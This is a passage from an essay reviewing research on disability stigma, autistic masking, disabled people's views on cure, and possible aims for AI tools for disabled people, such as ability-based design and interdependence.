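Wearing a bionic prosthesis closed about three-quarters of the gap in perceived competence without reducing perceived warmth. Participants rated "cyborgs" as cold as homeless people, one of the groups that people in such studies judge most harshly. Yet Meyer and Asbrock had told them that a cyborg is a person with an artificial part that restores or enhances function using some sort of feedback. Some wearers of bionic prostheses fit that definition, so the choice of word seems to have lowered perceived warmth by more than a point. This supports the critics' view that how people present a technology affects its users, although "cyborg" suggests a threat rather than a defect.

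The comparison probably exaggerates the device's effect, because "people with physical disabilities" may bring to mind someone with a much more severe impairment than a missing hand. In their second experiment, Meyer and Asbrock addressed this by showing 87 people photographs of men with particular impairments: a missing arm, missing legs or paralysis. Some participants saw men with simple equipment, such as a basic artificial arm or a wheelchair, and others saw men with more advanced devices. The average competence rating was 3.92 for the simple equipment, 4.23 for the intermediate devices and 4.29 for the most advanced. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

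The captions also told participants how much function each device restored, and "independent" was one of the three words in the competence score. A viewer who reads that a man's hand works well may reasonably conclude that he is more independent. This judgement is about what he can do, so it need not mean the viewer has become less prejudiced.

Bionic hands also differ from the products that critics object to most. Meyer and Asbrock contrast them with older flesh-coloured hands, which people wore to disguise a missing limb. Bionic hands often come in black or white with the maker's logo. They restore grip but make the impairment easier to see, so nobody wears one to pass as non-disabled. The experiments give good reason to reject the claim that corrective technology always stigmatises, but they are poor evidence about an app that trains Priya to look typical. They also don't show whether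 people who admire bionic hands think less of someone who prefers not to wear a prosthesis.

### When people apply the stigma to themselves

People with internalised stigma, also called self-stigma, accept other people's negative view of a trait they have. *Early Maladaptive Schemas and Self-Stigma in People with Physical Disabilities* describes how it may develop. People who expect rejection avoid company and have fewer chances of work and leisure. They may then blame themselves for these losses and think less of themselves, and this harm can continue even if nobody insults them again.

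*Examining the association between perceived stigma, its correlates, and restrictions in participation* found that almost all its disabled participants in Nepal had some internalised stigma, and 42% had a higher level of it. Scores were highest among people with several disabilities, and were also higher among people with no schooling, people with no work and people in the poorest households. *Self-stigma and depression among community-dwelling adults with physical disabilities in China* surveyed 280 adults and found a correlation of about 0.7 between self-stigma and depression.

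A correlation that high is rare in psychology, and part of it may come from the questions. Depressed people often feel worthless, so they may score highly on a questionnaire about feeling inferior whatever other people think of them. Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. *Determinants of changes in self-esteem after remission of first-episode psychosis* followed people recovering from a first episode of psychosis, a period of losing touch with reality, and found that their self-esteem rose as their internalised stigma fell. But according to the paper, its questionnaires on stigma and self-esteem are very similar, so to some extent it measured the same change twice.

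These studies make it plausible that people who see their impairment as a personal failing feel worse because of it. But the studies do not involve software, and the results from Nepal suggest that many other things affect how people feel. Losing a job or living in poverty could deepen a person's sense of inferiority far more than an app could, and feeling inferior could in turn make it harder to find work. A daily training programme that begins at age five might matter more than an app that an adult tries for a month, but this is also a guess.

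Some users may stop using a product they find insulting, which could protect them or deprive them of help they needed. They are also easy to overlook, because results that cover only people who finished a trial leave them out.

### Does stigma lead people to mask?

Priya responded by masking, which researchers usually call camouflaging. Most of the research concerns autistic adults. Autistic people often describe masking as a way to avoid bullying and rejection. In *Understanding Camouflaging as a Response to Autism-Related Stigma*, Perry, Mandy and colleagues (2021) surveyed 223 autistic adults to test whether masking is an individual's way of coping with a stigma attached to the whole group.

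Later surveys give limited support to the idea that stigma leads autistic people to mask. Zhuang, Bougoure and colleagues, in *Continuity, change, and psychosocial predictors of camouflaging in autistic adults*, questioned 226 people up to three times over two years. People who feared being judged negatively tended to mask more later on, but people who reported more stigma at the start did not. *Cross-cultural variation in experiences of acceptance, camouflaging and mental health difficulties* likewise found that only the strength of a person's autistic traits predicted how much they masked, not whether they accepted themselves or felt accepted by others.

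Stigma could still cause masking. Zhuang and colleagues measured stigma with just five questions, and people's answers varied considerably between occasions, which makes any effect harder to detect. Successful masking may also hide the relationship. If Priya masks because colleagues once mocked her, and her colleagues now assume she isn't autistic, she may report little stigma because she masks so much.

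### Does masking damage mental health?

People who mask more tend to have worse mental health. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mental Health Outcomes Associated with Camouflaging* (Khudiakova, Russell and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 16 studies. The last column of the table gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of the differences in people's mental health that masking could statistically account for.

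| Outcome | Correlation with masking | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.36 | 13% |
| Anxiety | 0.27 | 7% |
| Social anxiety | 0.24 | 6% |
| Well-being | −0.13 | 2% |

These relationships are modest but fairly consistent. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies, including interviews and surveys. Of the 24 papers that examined depression, 19 found more of it among people who masked more. The relationship also appeared in people who are not autistic, so the strain of masking may not be specific to autism.

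All the studies that Khudiakova and colleagues found measured masking and mental health at a single point in time, so they cannot show which came first. Masking may wear people out and make them anxious. Anxious people may also mask more because they dread being judged, and bullying could cause both. In *The impact of autism on the relations between social anxiety, camouflaging and depression*, a study of Taiwanese adolescents, the data were compatible with two models. In one, masking leads to social anxiety and then depression. In the other, social anxiety leads to masking and then depression.

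Another difficulty is that the usual masking questionnaire may partly measure social anxiety. Of its 25 statements, the group most closely related to poor mental health is about forcing oneself to fit in, and some statements in that group concern avoiding other people, which is also a sign of social anxiety. In *Does Camouflaging Predict Functioning, Distress, and Quality of Life for Autistic Adults?* (2026), Roisenberg and colleagues studied 113 autistic adults with social anxiety. Masking scores did not improve predictions of depression or distress once the researchers accounted for how socially anxious each person was and how much difficulty they had in social situations. This could mean that masking does no separate harm. It could also mean that masking harms people by making them socially anxious, in which case accounting for social anxiety would hide that harm.

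The best evidence on timing comes from the Netherlands. *Camouflaging in autism* (van der Putten, Mol and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 332 autistic adults aged 30 to 84 twice, about two years apart. At the start, people who masked heavily had more mental health difficulties, as in earlier research. Their mental health then improved slightly, whereas it should have worsened relative to everyone else's if masking steadily damaged it. On a scale of difficulties from 90 to 450, the results imply a fall of roughly nine points over two years for someone who masked much more than average, and a rise of about three for someone who masked much less. Initial mental health did not predict later changes in masking.

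The improvement is too small to justify recommending masking to anyone. Heavy maskers had worse scores to begin with, and people with unusually bad scores tend to move back towards the average. The pattern weakened when van der Putten and colleagues allowed for this, and it did not appear for anxiety or depression separately. Most people also gave their first answers before the pandemic and their second during it, when many may have had fewer people around them to mask in front of.

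The study also doesn't show that masking is harmless. Participants were 52 years old on average, and many had probably masked since childhood, so any damage could have happened decades earlier. Zhuang and colleagues also found that masking hardly changes in adulthood, and the effect of a habit is hard to detect when the habit stays the same throughout a study. Researchers would learn more by following teenagers as they begin to mask.

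An autistic adviser to the Dutch study offered another explanation for its result. After some years of being open about the diagnosis, this person had gone back to hiding it. The adviser wrote that hiding it had serious downsides but was still worth it on balance while society was not ready to accept people who are different. *A meta-ethnography of autistic people's experiences of social camouflaging* (Field and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mix of benefit and harm in 13 studies of autistic people's own accounts. People masked to cope with a society that was already harming their mental health, and many found that masking harmed it too. The strategies that seemed to work best were often the most tiring.

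Hodge and Meltzoff advise caution about interventions that encourage people to mask. This is sensible because many autistic people say masking harms them, although the surveys have not proved that it does. The advice applies directly to eye-contact trainers, but nobody knows how much they increase masking. The standard masking questionnaire is valid only for people aged 16 and over, whereas most AI tools that train autistic people to behave in typical ways are for children.

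### Health and opportunity can move in opposite directions

Masking may harm people's health but improve their opportunities, although the last link implies that both suffer together. Khudiakova and colleagues describe a doctoral study of 148 adults in the United States in which people who masked more had worse mental health but had achieved more in education and at work. Priya's forced eye contact might win her a promotion but leave her exhausted. An employer and a psychiatrist would then disagree about whether the app had worked if one saw only the promotion and the other only the exhaustion.

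Disabled people also face discrimination unrelated to any product. They have more unmet health needs than non-disabled people, use less preventive care and die earlier on average. Gooderham and colleagues attribute much of this to discrimination in health care and in society, but their review does not include data that could separate the effects of discrimination from those of impairment, poverty or badly designed services. A clinic may miss a wheelchair user's cancer because she cannot get onto the examination table, even if every member of staff respects her. Evidence that disabled people have worse health therefore does not by itself show that a curative app contributed to it.

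### The study that would test the chain

Researchers do not seem to have measured stigma before and after people used a curative AI product. Wang and colleagues describe no such study, and the main trials of eye-contact games, robots, emotion-reading glasses and the attention game EndeavorRx mostly measured behaviour, skills or symptoms. The closest study, of NeuroWise, measured attitudes before and after a chat, but NeuroWise coaches non-autistic people, so it is not curative.

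A suitable trial could use an interview-practice app for autistic adults and divide volunteers at random into three groups.

| Group | What they get |
|---|---|
| Deficit wording | The app, which calls little eye contact a deficit and marks each glance away as an error |
| Neutral wording | The same exercises, but the app says that some interviewers expect eye contact and simply records each glance away |
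| Waiting list | No app until the trial ends |

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of presenting the trait as a defect. If both did worse than the waiting-list group, the exercises would be the more likely cause. Researchers would measure internalised stigma, masking, anxiety and depression at the start and after eight weeks, six months and a year. They would also record who found work and who stopped using the app, and ask those who stopped why. If the critics are right, stigma should rise first, then masking, and later depression.

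A separate experiment could test how the descriptions affect onlookers. Half of a group of employers would read the deficit description of the app a candidate had used, and half would read the neutral one. All of them would then watch the same recorded interview, rate the candidate's warmth and competence, and say whether they would hire the person.

The main trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in stigma of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but worth knowing about. Only 104 of the 231 people who began Zhuang and colleagues' study completed the third survey. With similar losses, the trial would have to recruit nearly 900 people per group.

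Detecting an effect on depression would be even harder. Suppose the deficit wording increased masking by 0.2 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of 0.36 between masking and depression were causal. Depression would then rise by only 0.07 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 3,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. A trial of a few hundred people could still show whether the wording changes how they see themselves, but if it found no change in depression, that would be weak evidence that the wording has no effect on it.

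Software companies already show different wording to randomly chosen users to find out which version sells better. A company with enough users could run much of this trial by asking for their consent and adding a few short questionnaires.

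## Do disabled people want to be cured?

Disabled people disagree about cure, and their answers depend on their condition and on what they are asked. In some surveys people are asked whether they would accept a cure, in others what they would most like to recover, and in others what scientists should study. Doctors don't always ask what patients want. In *Disabled people don’t need to be fixed*, the journalist Lu describes a doctor who told her at nearly every appointment that they had to work towards removing the breathing tube in her neck. She has had it all her life and didn't want to lose it.

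### Activists and the magic pill

ADAPT is an American disability rights group whose members often risk arrest at protests. Hahn and Belt (2004), in *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists*, surveyed 156 disabled people at two of its demonstrations in the 1990s. Of the respondents, 47% agreed that they would not want their disability cured "even if I could take a magic pill", 45% disagreed and 8% were neutral.

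Hahn and Belt warn that ADAPT's members may not represent disabled people in general, or even other activists. People who get arrested for disability rights seem less likely than most to want a cure, so the 45% is at least as surprising as the 47%. The question also leaves out side effects, cost and the risk of failure, which make real decisions harder, so some people who would take a magic pill might still refuse an operation.

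Activists who felt glad or proud to be disabled were more likely to reject the pill, which is almost true by definition. A more informative finding is that activists disabled before the age of 18 were also more likely to reject it. Hahn and Belt think that a cure threatens a sense of self that these people have built around being disabled. Another possible reason is that they had been through more failed treatments and no longer believed in cures, but Hahn and Belt found no sign that they trusted doctors less.

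### Autistic people and their parents

Autistic people reject a cure by a much wider margin. Autistic Not Weird, a website run by an autistic teacher, surveyed 11,212 people online in late 2021, including 7,491 autistic people. It asked autistic people about a cure for themselves, and asked parents and carers about a cure for their autistic relatives.

| Who answered | Wanted a cure | Did not want one |
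|---|---|---|
| Autistic people, about themselves | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Autistic parents and carers | 9% | 79% |
| Non-autistic parents and carers | 26% | 52% |

The survey spread through social media and autism groups, so it probably overrepresented people who feel at home in those groups. A smaller study had a similar result. In *Whose Expertise Is It?*, Gillespie-Lynch, Kapp and colleagues (2017) asked 309 autistic and 327 non-autistic adults how important it was to find a cure. On a scale centred on zero, autistic people averaged −1.28 and non-autistic people 0.20. Some of the autistic minority who disagreed had painful reasons, and one wrote that life with autism sometimes did not feel worth living. Another person was content to be autistic but would not deny a cure to anyone else.

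Children may feel differently from adults. In the Autistic Not Weird survey, 32 respondents were under 13, of whom 14 said they liked being autistic and 10 said they did not. Among all autistic respondents, over 60% liked it and 12% did not. Children may come to like being autistic as they grow up, or unhappy children may become adults who avoid surveys about autism. The sample of children is too small to support a firm conclusion, but most AI tools for autistic people are for children, and adults' answers cannot simply replace theirs.

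People who reject a cure often still want help. *Community views of neurodiversity, models of disability and autism intervention* (2024) surveyed 504 people, 278 of them autistic. Supporters of the neurodiversity movement, which regards autism as part of natural human variety, opposed teaching autistic people to act less autistic. Yet respondents widely supported teaching practical skills. Even people who blamed society for all the difficulties of disability were somewhat open to trying to cure depression and epilepsy.

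Parents and professionals share more of these priorities than one might expect from the argument about cure. In *Community perspectives on the appropriateness and importance of support goals*, Waddington, Minnell and colleagues (2023) asked 87 autistic adults, 159 parents and 80 professionals in Australia and New Zealand what support for young autistic children should achieve. All three groups gave high priority to improving the child's quality of life, reducing harmful behaviour and changing how adults support the child. According to the summary in *Community Priorities for Outcomes Targeted During Professional Supports for Autistic Children*, changing the child's autistic characteristics came near the bottom, and autistic adults rated it lower than the others did. A developer following any group's priorities would therefore probably not start with a game that trains eye contact.

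Views on genetic research are more mixed. In *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals* (Fajutrao Falk, Hellquist and Tammimies, 2026), 70% of 213 autistic respondents said they would take part in research on the genetic causes of autism, but 61% worried to a large or very large extent that somebody would misuse the results. In their comments, respondents feared that autistic fetuses would be aborted and that autistic people would be pressured to accept a cure. People who volunteer may want better treatment for epilepsy or an explanation of their autism, so researchers should not assume that volunteers support a cure.

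### Treatments in 24th place

Critics of autism technology often cite the survey *What are the autism research priorities of autistic adults in Scotland?* (Cage, Crompton and colleagues, 2024). It asked 225 autistic adults to rate 25 research topics from 1 to 5 and then rank them. Autistic and non-autistic researchers had drawn up the list of topics together. The table shows some of the results.

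| Rank | Topic | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mental health and well-being | 4.69 |
| 10 | Life skills | 4.29 |
| 11 | Language and communication, including alternatives to speech | 4.32 |
| 23 | Genetics and biology | 3.24 |
| 24 | Treatments and interventions | 2.47 |
| 25 | Causes of autism | 2.56 |

Hundt and colleagues use this ranking to argue that most research on robots for autistic people pursues one of their lowest priorities. The topic's wording partly supports this argument, because its examples of treatment were applied behaviour analysis and social skills training, which most of the robots offer. But the same wording makes the ranking weak evidence against treatment in general. Someone who wanted better therapy for anxiety would have chosen mental health, which came first. A robot that helped a child communicate with pictures could fall under the 11th topic, which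 people rated highly.

Respondents also disagreed about treatments more than about any other topic. Most (61%) put treatments among their bottom three topics, but 4% put them among their top three.

The survey probably missed many autistic people with learning disabilities, as only six respondents had help answering. Cage and colleagues suggest that communication might have ranked higher if more people with learning disabilities had taken part. They offered paper copies to organisations that support autistic people, but none accepted. Nobody replied from five council areas, including Orkney and Shetland, and the respondents were unusually well educated. However, about a fifth of them used an easy-read version with pictures and simpler language, which may have brought in some people whom other surveys miss.

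### Who speaks for people with profound autism?

Some parents say such surveys leave out the people who most need treatment. In 2021 an expert commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need an adult at hand day and night, usually because they have a severe intellectual disability or very little language. American researchers estimated in 2023 that about 27% of autistic eight-year-olds fit a similar description.

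Advocates for autistic people with high support needs argue that speaking autistic adults do not represent this group. They say that someone who can write an essay against cure does not know what life is like for a man who cannot speak, injures himself and will never live alone. They also argue that nobody will look for treatments for people like him if speaking adults decide what researchers study. Gillespie-Lynch and colleagues quote a mother who says the neurodiversity movement consists of "high-functioning individuals opposed to medical research" because they do not need it themselves.

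They reply that the movement's members vary widely in the support they need, and that a label such as "high-functioning" can hide a person's difficulties and keep them from getting help. Some autistic people who cannot speak also write their own arguments against a cure. In the Autistic Not Weird survey, non-speaking respondents with learning difficulties rejected a cure about as often as other respondents. The website argues that it would be odd if people who could not answer a survey held the opposite view.

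The disabilities that prevent someone from answering a survey may also be reasons to want treatment. Autistic respondents who wanted a cure were nearly twice as likely as autistic respondents overall to have a learning disability, though most respondents with learning disabilities did not want a cure. Similarly, *Contributing to an autism biobank* found that support for genetic testing was clearest among parents whose autistic children also had an intellectual disability. In *Knowledge, attitudes, and perspectives on gene therapy for Fragile X syndrome*, 94% of 342 caregivers said they would consider gene therapy for the syndrome, an inherited condition that often causes intellectual disability.

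Suppose that a quarter of autistic people cannot answer surveys, and that among the rest 10% want a cure and 80% do not. If everyone in the missing quarter wanted a cure, 32.5% of all autistic people would want one and 60% would not. In this example, including the missing people could not reverse the overall result, though a badly skewed sample of the others could. But the majority's view is not a reliable guide to what a particular man who cannot speak would choose.

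His parents know his habits and his distress better than a stranger does, but the demands of his care also fall on them, which may affect what they want for him. Another autistic adult may understand why a noisy room is unbearable but may never have needed constant supervision. A developer can also learn from the man himself. If he pushes a device away every morning, that is evidence about what he wants. If he hits his head because he has toothache, software that helped his carers recognise pain would serve a goal that autistic adults, parents and professionals all rated highly. Developers could build it without deciding whether autism needs a cure.

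### What people with spinal cord injuries want back first

Researchers usually ask people with spinal cord injuries which functions they most want to recover. In 2004 the scientist Kim Anderson reported the answers of 681 people. Those with quadriplegia, or paralysis of the arms and legs, most often chose arm and hand function. Those with paraplegia, who keep the use of their arms, most often chose sexual function.

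The Japanese survey *Gaps in recovery priorities* (Samejima, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026) asked 103 people with spinal cord injuries for their priorities, and asked 85 professionals, mostly physiotherapists and occupational therapists, to guess what those priorities were. People with paralysed arms again put their arms and hands first, while people with paraplegia put bladder function first. The professionals underestimated the importance of the bladder, bowel and sexual function, and overestimated that of blood pressure and mental health.

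These priorities make sense in daily life. Samejima and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of people with spinal cord injuries spent more than half an hour on each bowel routine. Fear of a leak can also keep someone at home, even in a town with plenty of ramps. Blood pressure often drops when newly injured patients first sit up, and most of the professionals worked in hospitals, where they see this happen.

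The results only partly support the complaint that the public thinks every paralysed person's one goal is to walk. Walking was not most people's first choice in Japan, but it ranked high, and the professionals did not significantly overestimate its importance. In *Functional recovery priorities and community rehabilitation service preferences*, a survey of people of Chinese background, those with paraplegia ranked walking second, after bladder and bowel function. Samejima and colleagues cite an Indian study in which walking came first.

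All these surveys assume that people want to recover something, so they cannot show how many would refuse. The Japanese survey also discarded more than half of its responses, mainly because people left items blank or gave two functions the same rank. Still, a company that builds a walking exoskeleton because walking is the most visible thing its users cannot do should at least ask them about bladder control. An implant that restored it would treat the impairment itself without making a wheelchair user look less disabled.

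### Deaf people, implants and gene therapy

Adults who already use cochlear implants often want them to work better. In *Patient perspectives on the need for improved hearing rehabilitation*, 81 German users said they mainly wanted to understand speech in noisy places and to enjoy music more. Over two-thirds were older than 60, and many had probably lost their hearing after a life among hearing people and wanted it back.

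Deaf people who grew up signing may have no such loss to repair. The Deaf Icelanders interviewed for *Deaf Identity Under Pressure* described sign language as their mother tongue and the Deaf community as what keeps them alive. All of them worried about the community's future because they saw fewer people joining as implants became common. Iceland's Deaf community is so small that even an implant that is good for a child can leave other Deaf people with noticeably fewer people to talk to, if the child grows up without signing.

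Cochlear implants don't always separate people from Deaf culture. *Impact of Genetic Counseling and Connexin-26 and Connexin-30 Testing on Deaf Identity* describes two studies in which implant users were more likely than other deaf people to identify with the hearing world. But in one study, the two groups held similar beliefs about deafness and Deaf culture. In the other, they were about equally likely to feel at home in both the hearing and Deaf worlds.

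Gene therapy makes the disagreement more urgent, because it can come much closer to a cure. *OTOF Gene Therapy* (Wang, Moser and Petit, 2026) describes a treatment that restored nearly normal hearing in people with one rare form of inherited deafness, and presents it as a treatment for early life. There is little evidence of what deaf people think about it, and most of those who would receive it are too young to ask. An older British survey, reported by Anna Middleton and colleagues in 1998, asked about genetic testing, and 55% of 87 deaf people at a conference on Deaf culture thought it would do more harm than good. But people who attend such a conference are no more typical of deaf people than ADAPT's members are of disabled people, and their views on testing may not match their views on treatment.

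### When the impairment itself hurts

For people in constant pain, the body is often the main problem. *Recovery priorities in degenerative cervical myelopathy* surveyed people whose spinal cord is squeezed by worn bones and discs in the neck. Pain relief was the top recovery priority for 40% of them, twice as many as chose walking.

In the 1980s, the Canadian philosopher Susan Wendell developed myalgic encephalomyelitis, an illness that causes exhaustion and pain. In *The Rejected Body* (1996) and a later essay, she argues that disability politics has relied too much on "healthy disabled" people, whose impairments are stable and who do not feel ill. A man who has used a wheelchair since a car crash may need no medical care most of the time. Wendell's illness would still exhaust her in a perfectly just society, and a lift at work does not help on a day when she cannot get out of bed. She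 therefore thinks people like her have good reason to want treatment, though they also need society to change. Many jobs, for example, demand a pace that people with fluctuating energy cannot keep up.

Wendell also questions whether wanting treatment means rejecting one's disabled self. She writes that she cannot wish she had never fallen ill, because the illness made her a person she is glad to be. Alice Wong, who founded the Disability Visibility Project and had a progressive muscle disease, similarly distinguished harmful talk about cure from "the legitimate desire for relief and treatment" when she spoke to Lu. Surgery on her spine had improved her life without curing her.

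Surveys of disabled people may miss many people with illnesses who do not call themselves disabled. Half of those interviewed for *Cancer Survivors’ Disability Experiences and Identities* rejected the word, although many had lasting impairments. Some people want a cure partly because of stigma. *What is a cure through gene therapy?* discusses people with hepatitis C, a liver infection that can spread through shared needles, who hoped that clearing the virus would free them from the label "drug user". Some were disappointed when it changed their lives less than they had expected, and other people may keep using the label after the virus is gone.

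### Eli Clare's argument with cure

In *Ideology of Cure*, a chapter of his book *Brilliant Imperfection* (2017), the writer Eli Clare says he would refuse a cure for his cerebral palsy because he has no idea who he would be without his tremor and slurred speech. He also says he owes his life to medicine. Surgeons removed a large cyst that had grown beside him in the womb, and after he was born a week later, antibiotics and an incubator kept him alive. All his life, strangers have offered him prayers, crystals and vitamins, assuming he would want a cure.

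Clare calls cure an ideology because it carries a set of assumptions as well as treatments. He starts from a dictionary definition of cure as the restoration of health. To restore something, people must believe that it is damaged, that its earlier state was better, and that they should return it to that state. Cure adds the assumption that the damage lies entirely in the individual. Clare has had cerebral palsy since birth, so he has no earlier state to return to. Strangers who want to bring back a Clare without a tremor have imagined him from an idea of what is normal.

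This argument explains why it is misleading to speak of "restoring" such a person, but it does not show that the change would be bad for him. Someone born short-sighted has no sharp sight to go back to but can still be glad of glasses. The argument is also weaker for people who became disabled later. Clare's main example is Christopher Reeve, an actor who was paralysed in a riding accident and campaigned for a cure. Clare had long criticised Reeve for using his fame to support research instead of access, jobs and keeping people out of nursing homes. Then Clare watched a documentary in which Reeve, who had just received a device to help him breathe, smelled coffee, an orange and chocolate mint after eight years without a sense of smell. The scene made Clare take Reeve's loss more seriously, though he still thought the film was propaganda.

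A friend did more to change Clare's approach. He was on stage attacking cure when he saw her at the back of the room and remembered that she had nearly died of cancer. He realised he did not know what cure meant to her. Over dinner she said that she was not at war with her body, but that she would not "passively let my cancerous cells have their way with me". Clare concludes that people do not have to accept cure wholeheartedly or reject it outright. He still opposes using cure to get rid of kinds of people, but he no longer treats another person's wish for it as a mistake.

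### Is disability a "mere difference"?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who turns down a cure is giving up a better life. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a "mere difference". It can make particular things harder or impossible, she says, but it does not by itself make people worse off overall. Deaf people miss out on music, just as men miss out on pregnancy, but we can't judge from this how well their lives go as a whole. She accepts that disability makes some people's lives worse, and that many disabled people would be worse off in today's society because of prejudice. Her claim covers only physical disability, so it does not directly apply to autism.

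Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say, and many say they are glad to be disabled. She thinks others need a good reason to disbelieve them. If a gay man says he is happy to be gay, hardly anyone now replies that he must be mistaken because straight people have it easier.

The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu define a disability as a lasting trait that makes a particular person's life go worse in that person's circumstances, leaving aside the effects of prejudice. Deafness could then be a disability for a violinist but not for someone in a signing family. Like Barnes, they deny that being unusual is bad in itself. Unlike her, they think blindness or paralysis would often still make life worse in a society without prejudice.

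Their sharpest exchange is about causing disability. If deafness is a mere difference, it seems nobody should object to a drug that deafens people. Barnes answers that slipping such a drug into a hearing woman's coffee would be wrong in the same way as secretly changing her sexual orientation, because it would be done without her consent and she would have to rebuild much of her life. That answer works well for adults, but a newborn has no life to rebuild, so for babies Barnes relies on a more general rule against drastically changing another person without a good reason.

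Kahane and Savulescu reply that, under this rule, if interference makes it wrong to deafen a hearing baby, it should be just as wrong to give a deaf baby hearing, and most people find that hard to believe. Barnes could say that a hearing child will escape prejudice. But the same reasoning would support changing a gay child's orientation in a homophobic town, which she would not accept. She can instead keep the rule and say that prejudice explains why people object to deafening a baby but not to giving one hearing. That position is consistent, but it is demanding now that gene therapy can give some deaf children hearing.

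Choosing which child to have is different from curing someone, because nobody's body changes. *Ideology of Cure* mentions Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a deaf couple whom critics called selfish for seeking a deaf sperm donor. On Barnes's view, they did nothing wrong, because the child would not otherwise have existed and being deaf is no worse than being hearing. Savulescu thinks parents have a moral reason to choose the child likely to have the best life, but he defended the couple's freedom to decide.

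Barnes's view is most convincing for stable, painless impairments that people have had since childhood, and much less so for an illness like Wendell's. Developers have to address the dispute when they build something permanent for babies, who cannot accept or refuse it. They can mostly leave it unresolved when they build devices for adults, such as exoskeletons, because both sides would let adults choose.

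### Happier than outsiders expect

The finding that many disabled people rate their lives much higher than other people expect, often called the disability paradox, supports Barnes's appeal to testimony. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues reported that only 18% of American emergency staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people with such an injury were glad to be alive. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found in 1999 that 54% of 153 people with moderate or serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Outsiders' guesses also matter outside these studies, because the public's ratings of imagined impairments are used to calculate QALYs.

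One explanation is that outsiders misjudge what life with a disability is like. People asked to imagine paralysis may picture the first week in hospital and forget the ordinary days that follow. Jason Riis and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 49 healthy people and 49 people on dialysis, who spend hours each week attached to a machine that cleans their blood. For a week, both groups recorded their current mood whenever a handheld computer prompted them. Their moods were about the same, yet the healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel much worse.

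People in a good mood may still want a cure. Many people on dialysis would gladly take a new kidney, because they want to travel, eat what they like and live longer. A high rating is good evidence that a life is worth living, but a developer cannot tell from it whether the person would like to change something.

The other explanation is that people adapt, which can mean several things. Suppose Omar, who used to go to concerts every week, rates his life 8 out of 10 five years after a spinal cord injury. He may have come to love wheelchair rugby, in which case his life really is going well. He may mean 8 for someone in his position, which would make his answer hard to compare with anyone else's. Or he may have stopped wanting to go to concerts because the hall has steps. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this last kind of change to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides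 they are sour.

People who favour cure often discount what disabled people say on the grounds that they have adapted to their situation. But if Omar has given up concerts because of the steps, his contentment hides the need for a ramp as much as the need for a cure. Barnes adds that adaptation alone is not a reason to dismiss a preference. People also adapt to marriage and parenthood, so a critic needs separate grounds for thinking the new situation is bad.

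Adaptation also seems incomplete. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British surveys that questioned the same people every year, before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell and, on average, recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) found a partial recovery in British data. So becoming disabled seems to make many people less satisfied with their lives for years, though lost income and inaccessible buildings may account for some of that.

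If outsiders are wrong, a team of non-disabled engineers will tend to overestimate how much users would gain from losing an impairment, and may miss more mundane problems such as bladder care. The team should get its priorities from users and treat clinicians' guesses with caution. If people adapt, contented users may underestimate a device they have never tried. Omar might say he has no use for an exoskeleton, then borrow one for three months and change his mind. Or he might find that it takes twenty minutes to put on and go back to his wheelchair. His opinion after using both would be worth more than his first answer or an engineer's prediction. Someone injured last month may also want different things in five years.

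People can't try a retinal implant or a gene therapy for three months before deciding whether to keep it. The people best placed to judge such treatments are those who have lived both with and without the ability in question, such as adults who lost their hearing and later received an implant. Their experience is a good guide for others who lose their hearing as adults, but a much poorer one for a deaf child born to a signing family, who would be gaining a sense she has never had and might lose some fluency in her parents' language.

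## What should AI for disabled people aim for instead?

People who turn down eye-contact training may still want software that helps them through a supermarket or a meeting. Researchers have proposed several goals for such software, none of which involves making the user more typical. Each has a working project or at least a detailed study behind it, and each has a weakness.

### Fitting the machine to the person

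In ability-based design, which Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues set out in 2011, developers start from what a person can do and adapt the system to it. For example, someone with a tremor may struggle to hit the small targets in a computer menu with a mouse. They could buy a device that steadies the pointer, but with ability-based design the software would draw a menu that suits a shaky hand.

SUPPLE++, a program that Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues tested in 2008, draws such menus automatically. The user completes a short set of tests, such as pointing and dragging, and the program estimates how long they would need with each possible layout and picks the quickest. People with motor impairments were about 26% faster with these layouts than with the manufacturers' standard ones, made 73% fewer errors and found them less tiring. Like a gait laboratory, SUPPLE++ measures its users, but it uses the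 results to choose a menu, so users don't have to get closer to a typical score.

However, the tests only measure how a person performs on one occasion. Someone with multiple sclerosis may point accurately in the morning but badly by evening, when the same layout no longer suits them. The approach also works best on things a developer controls, such as menus, and can't change physical barriers such as stairs.

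Ability-based design usually helps a person manage alone. In *Transreal tracing*, Spiel (2022) questions whether independence should be the goal, since everyone relies on other people and on machines. The alternative is interdependence, which Cynthia Bennett, Erin Brady and Stacy Branham brought into research on assistive technology in 2018. A developer who adopts it tries to help people support one another.

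Be My Eyes, an app that a visually impaired Dane started in 2015, fits the idea of interdependence, although it is older than that paper. A blind person makes a video call to a sighted volunteer, who might read out the date on a milk carton. In 2023 the app added an AI model that describes photographs, and a user who doubts its answer can still call a volunteer. A developer who wanted users to be independent might count that call as a failure, but it is part of the service if the aim is interdependence.

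The weakness of interdependence is that it requires other people to be available, kind and discreet. A blind woman may much prefer to have software read her pregnancy test than to ask a stranger. A government could also praise interdependence while leaving disabled people to rely on unpaid relatives.

### Changing the people around the user

AI can also train non-disabled people, as NeuroBridge does with its character Julia. For autism, the double empathy problem is one reason to do this. A historical example is Martha's Vineyard, an American island where deafness was once common and hearing people also used sign language. *Cripping AI* notes that the people who seemed disabled there were those who could not sign.

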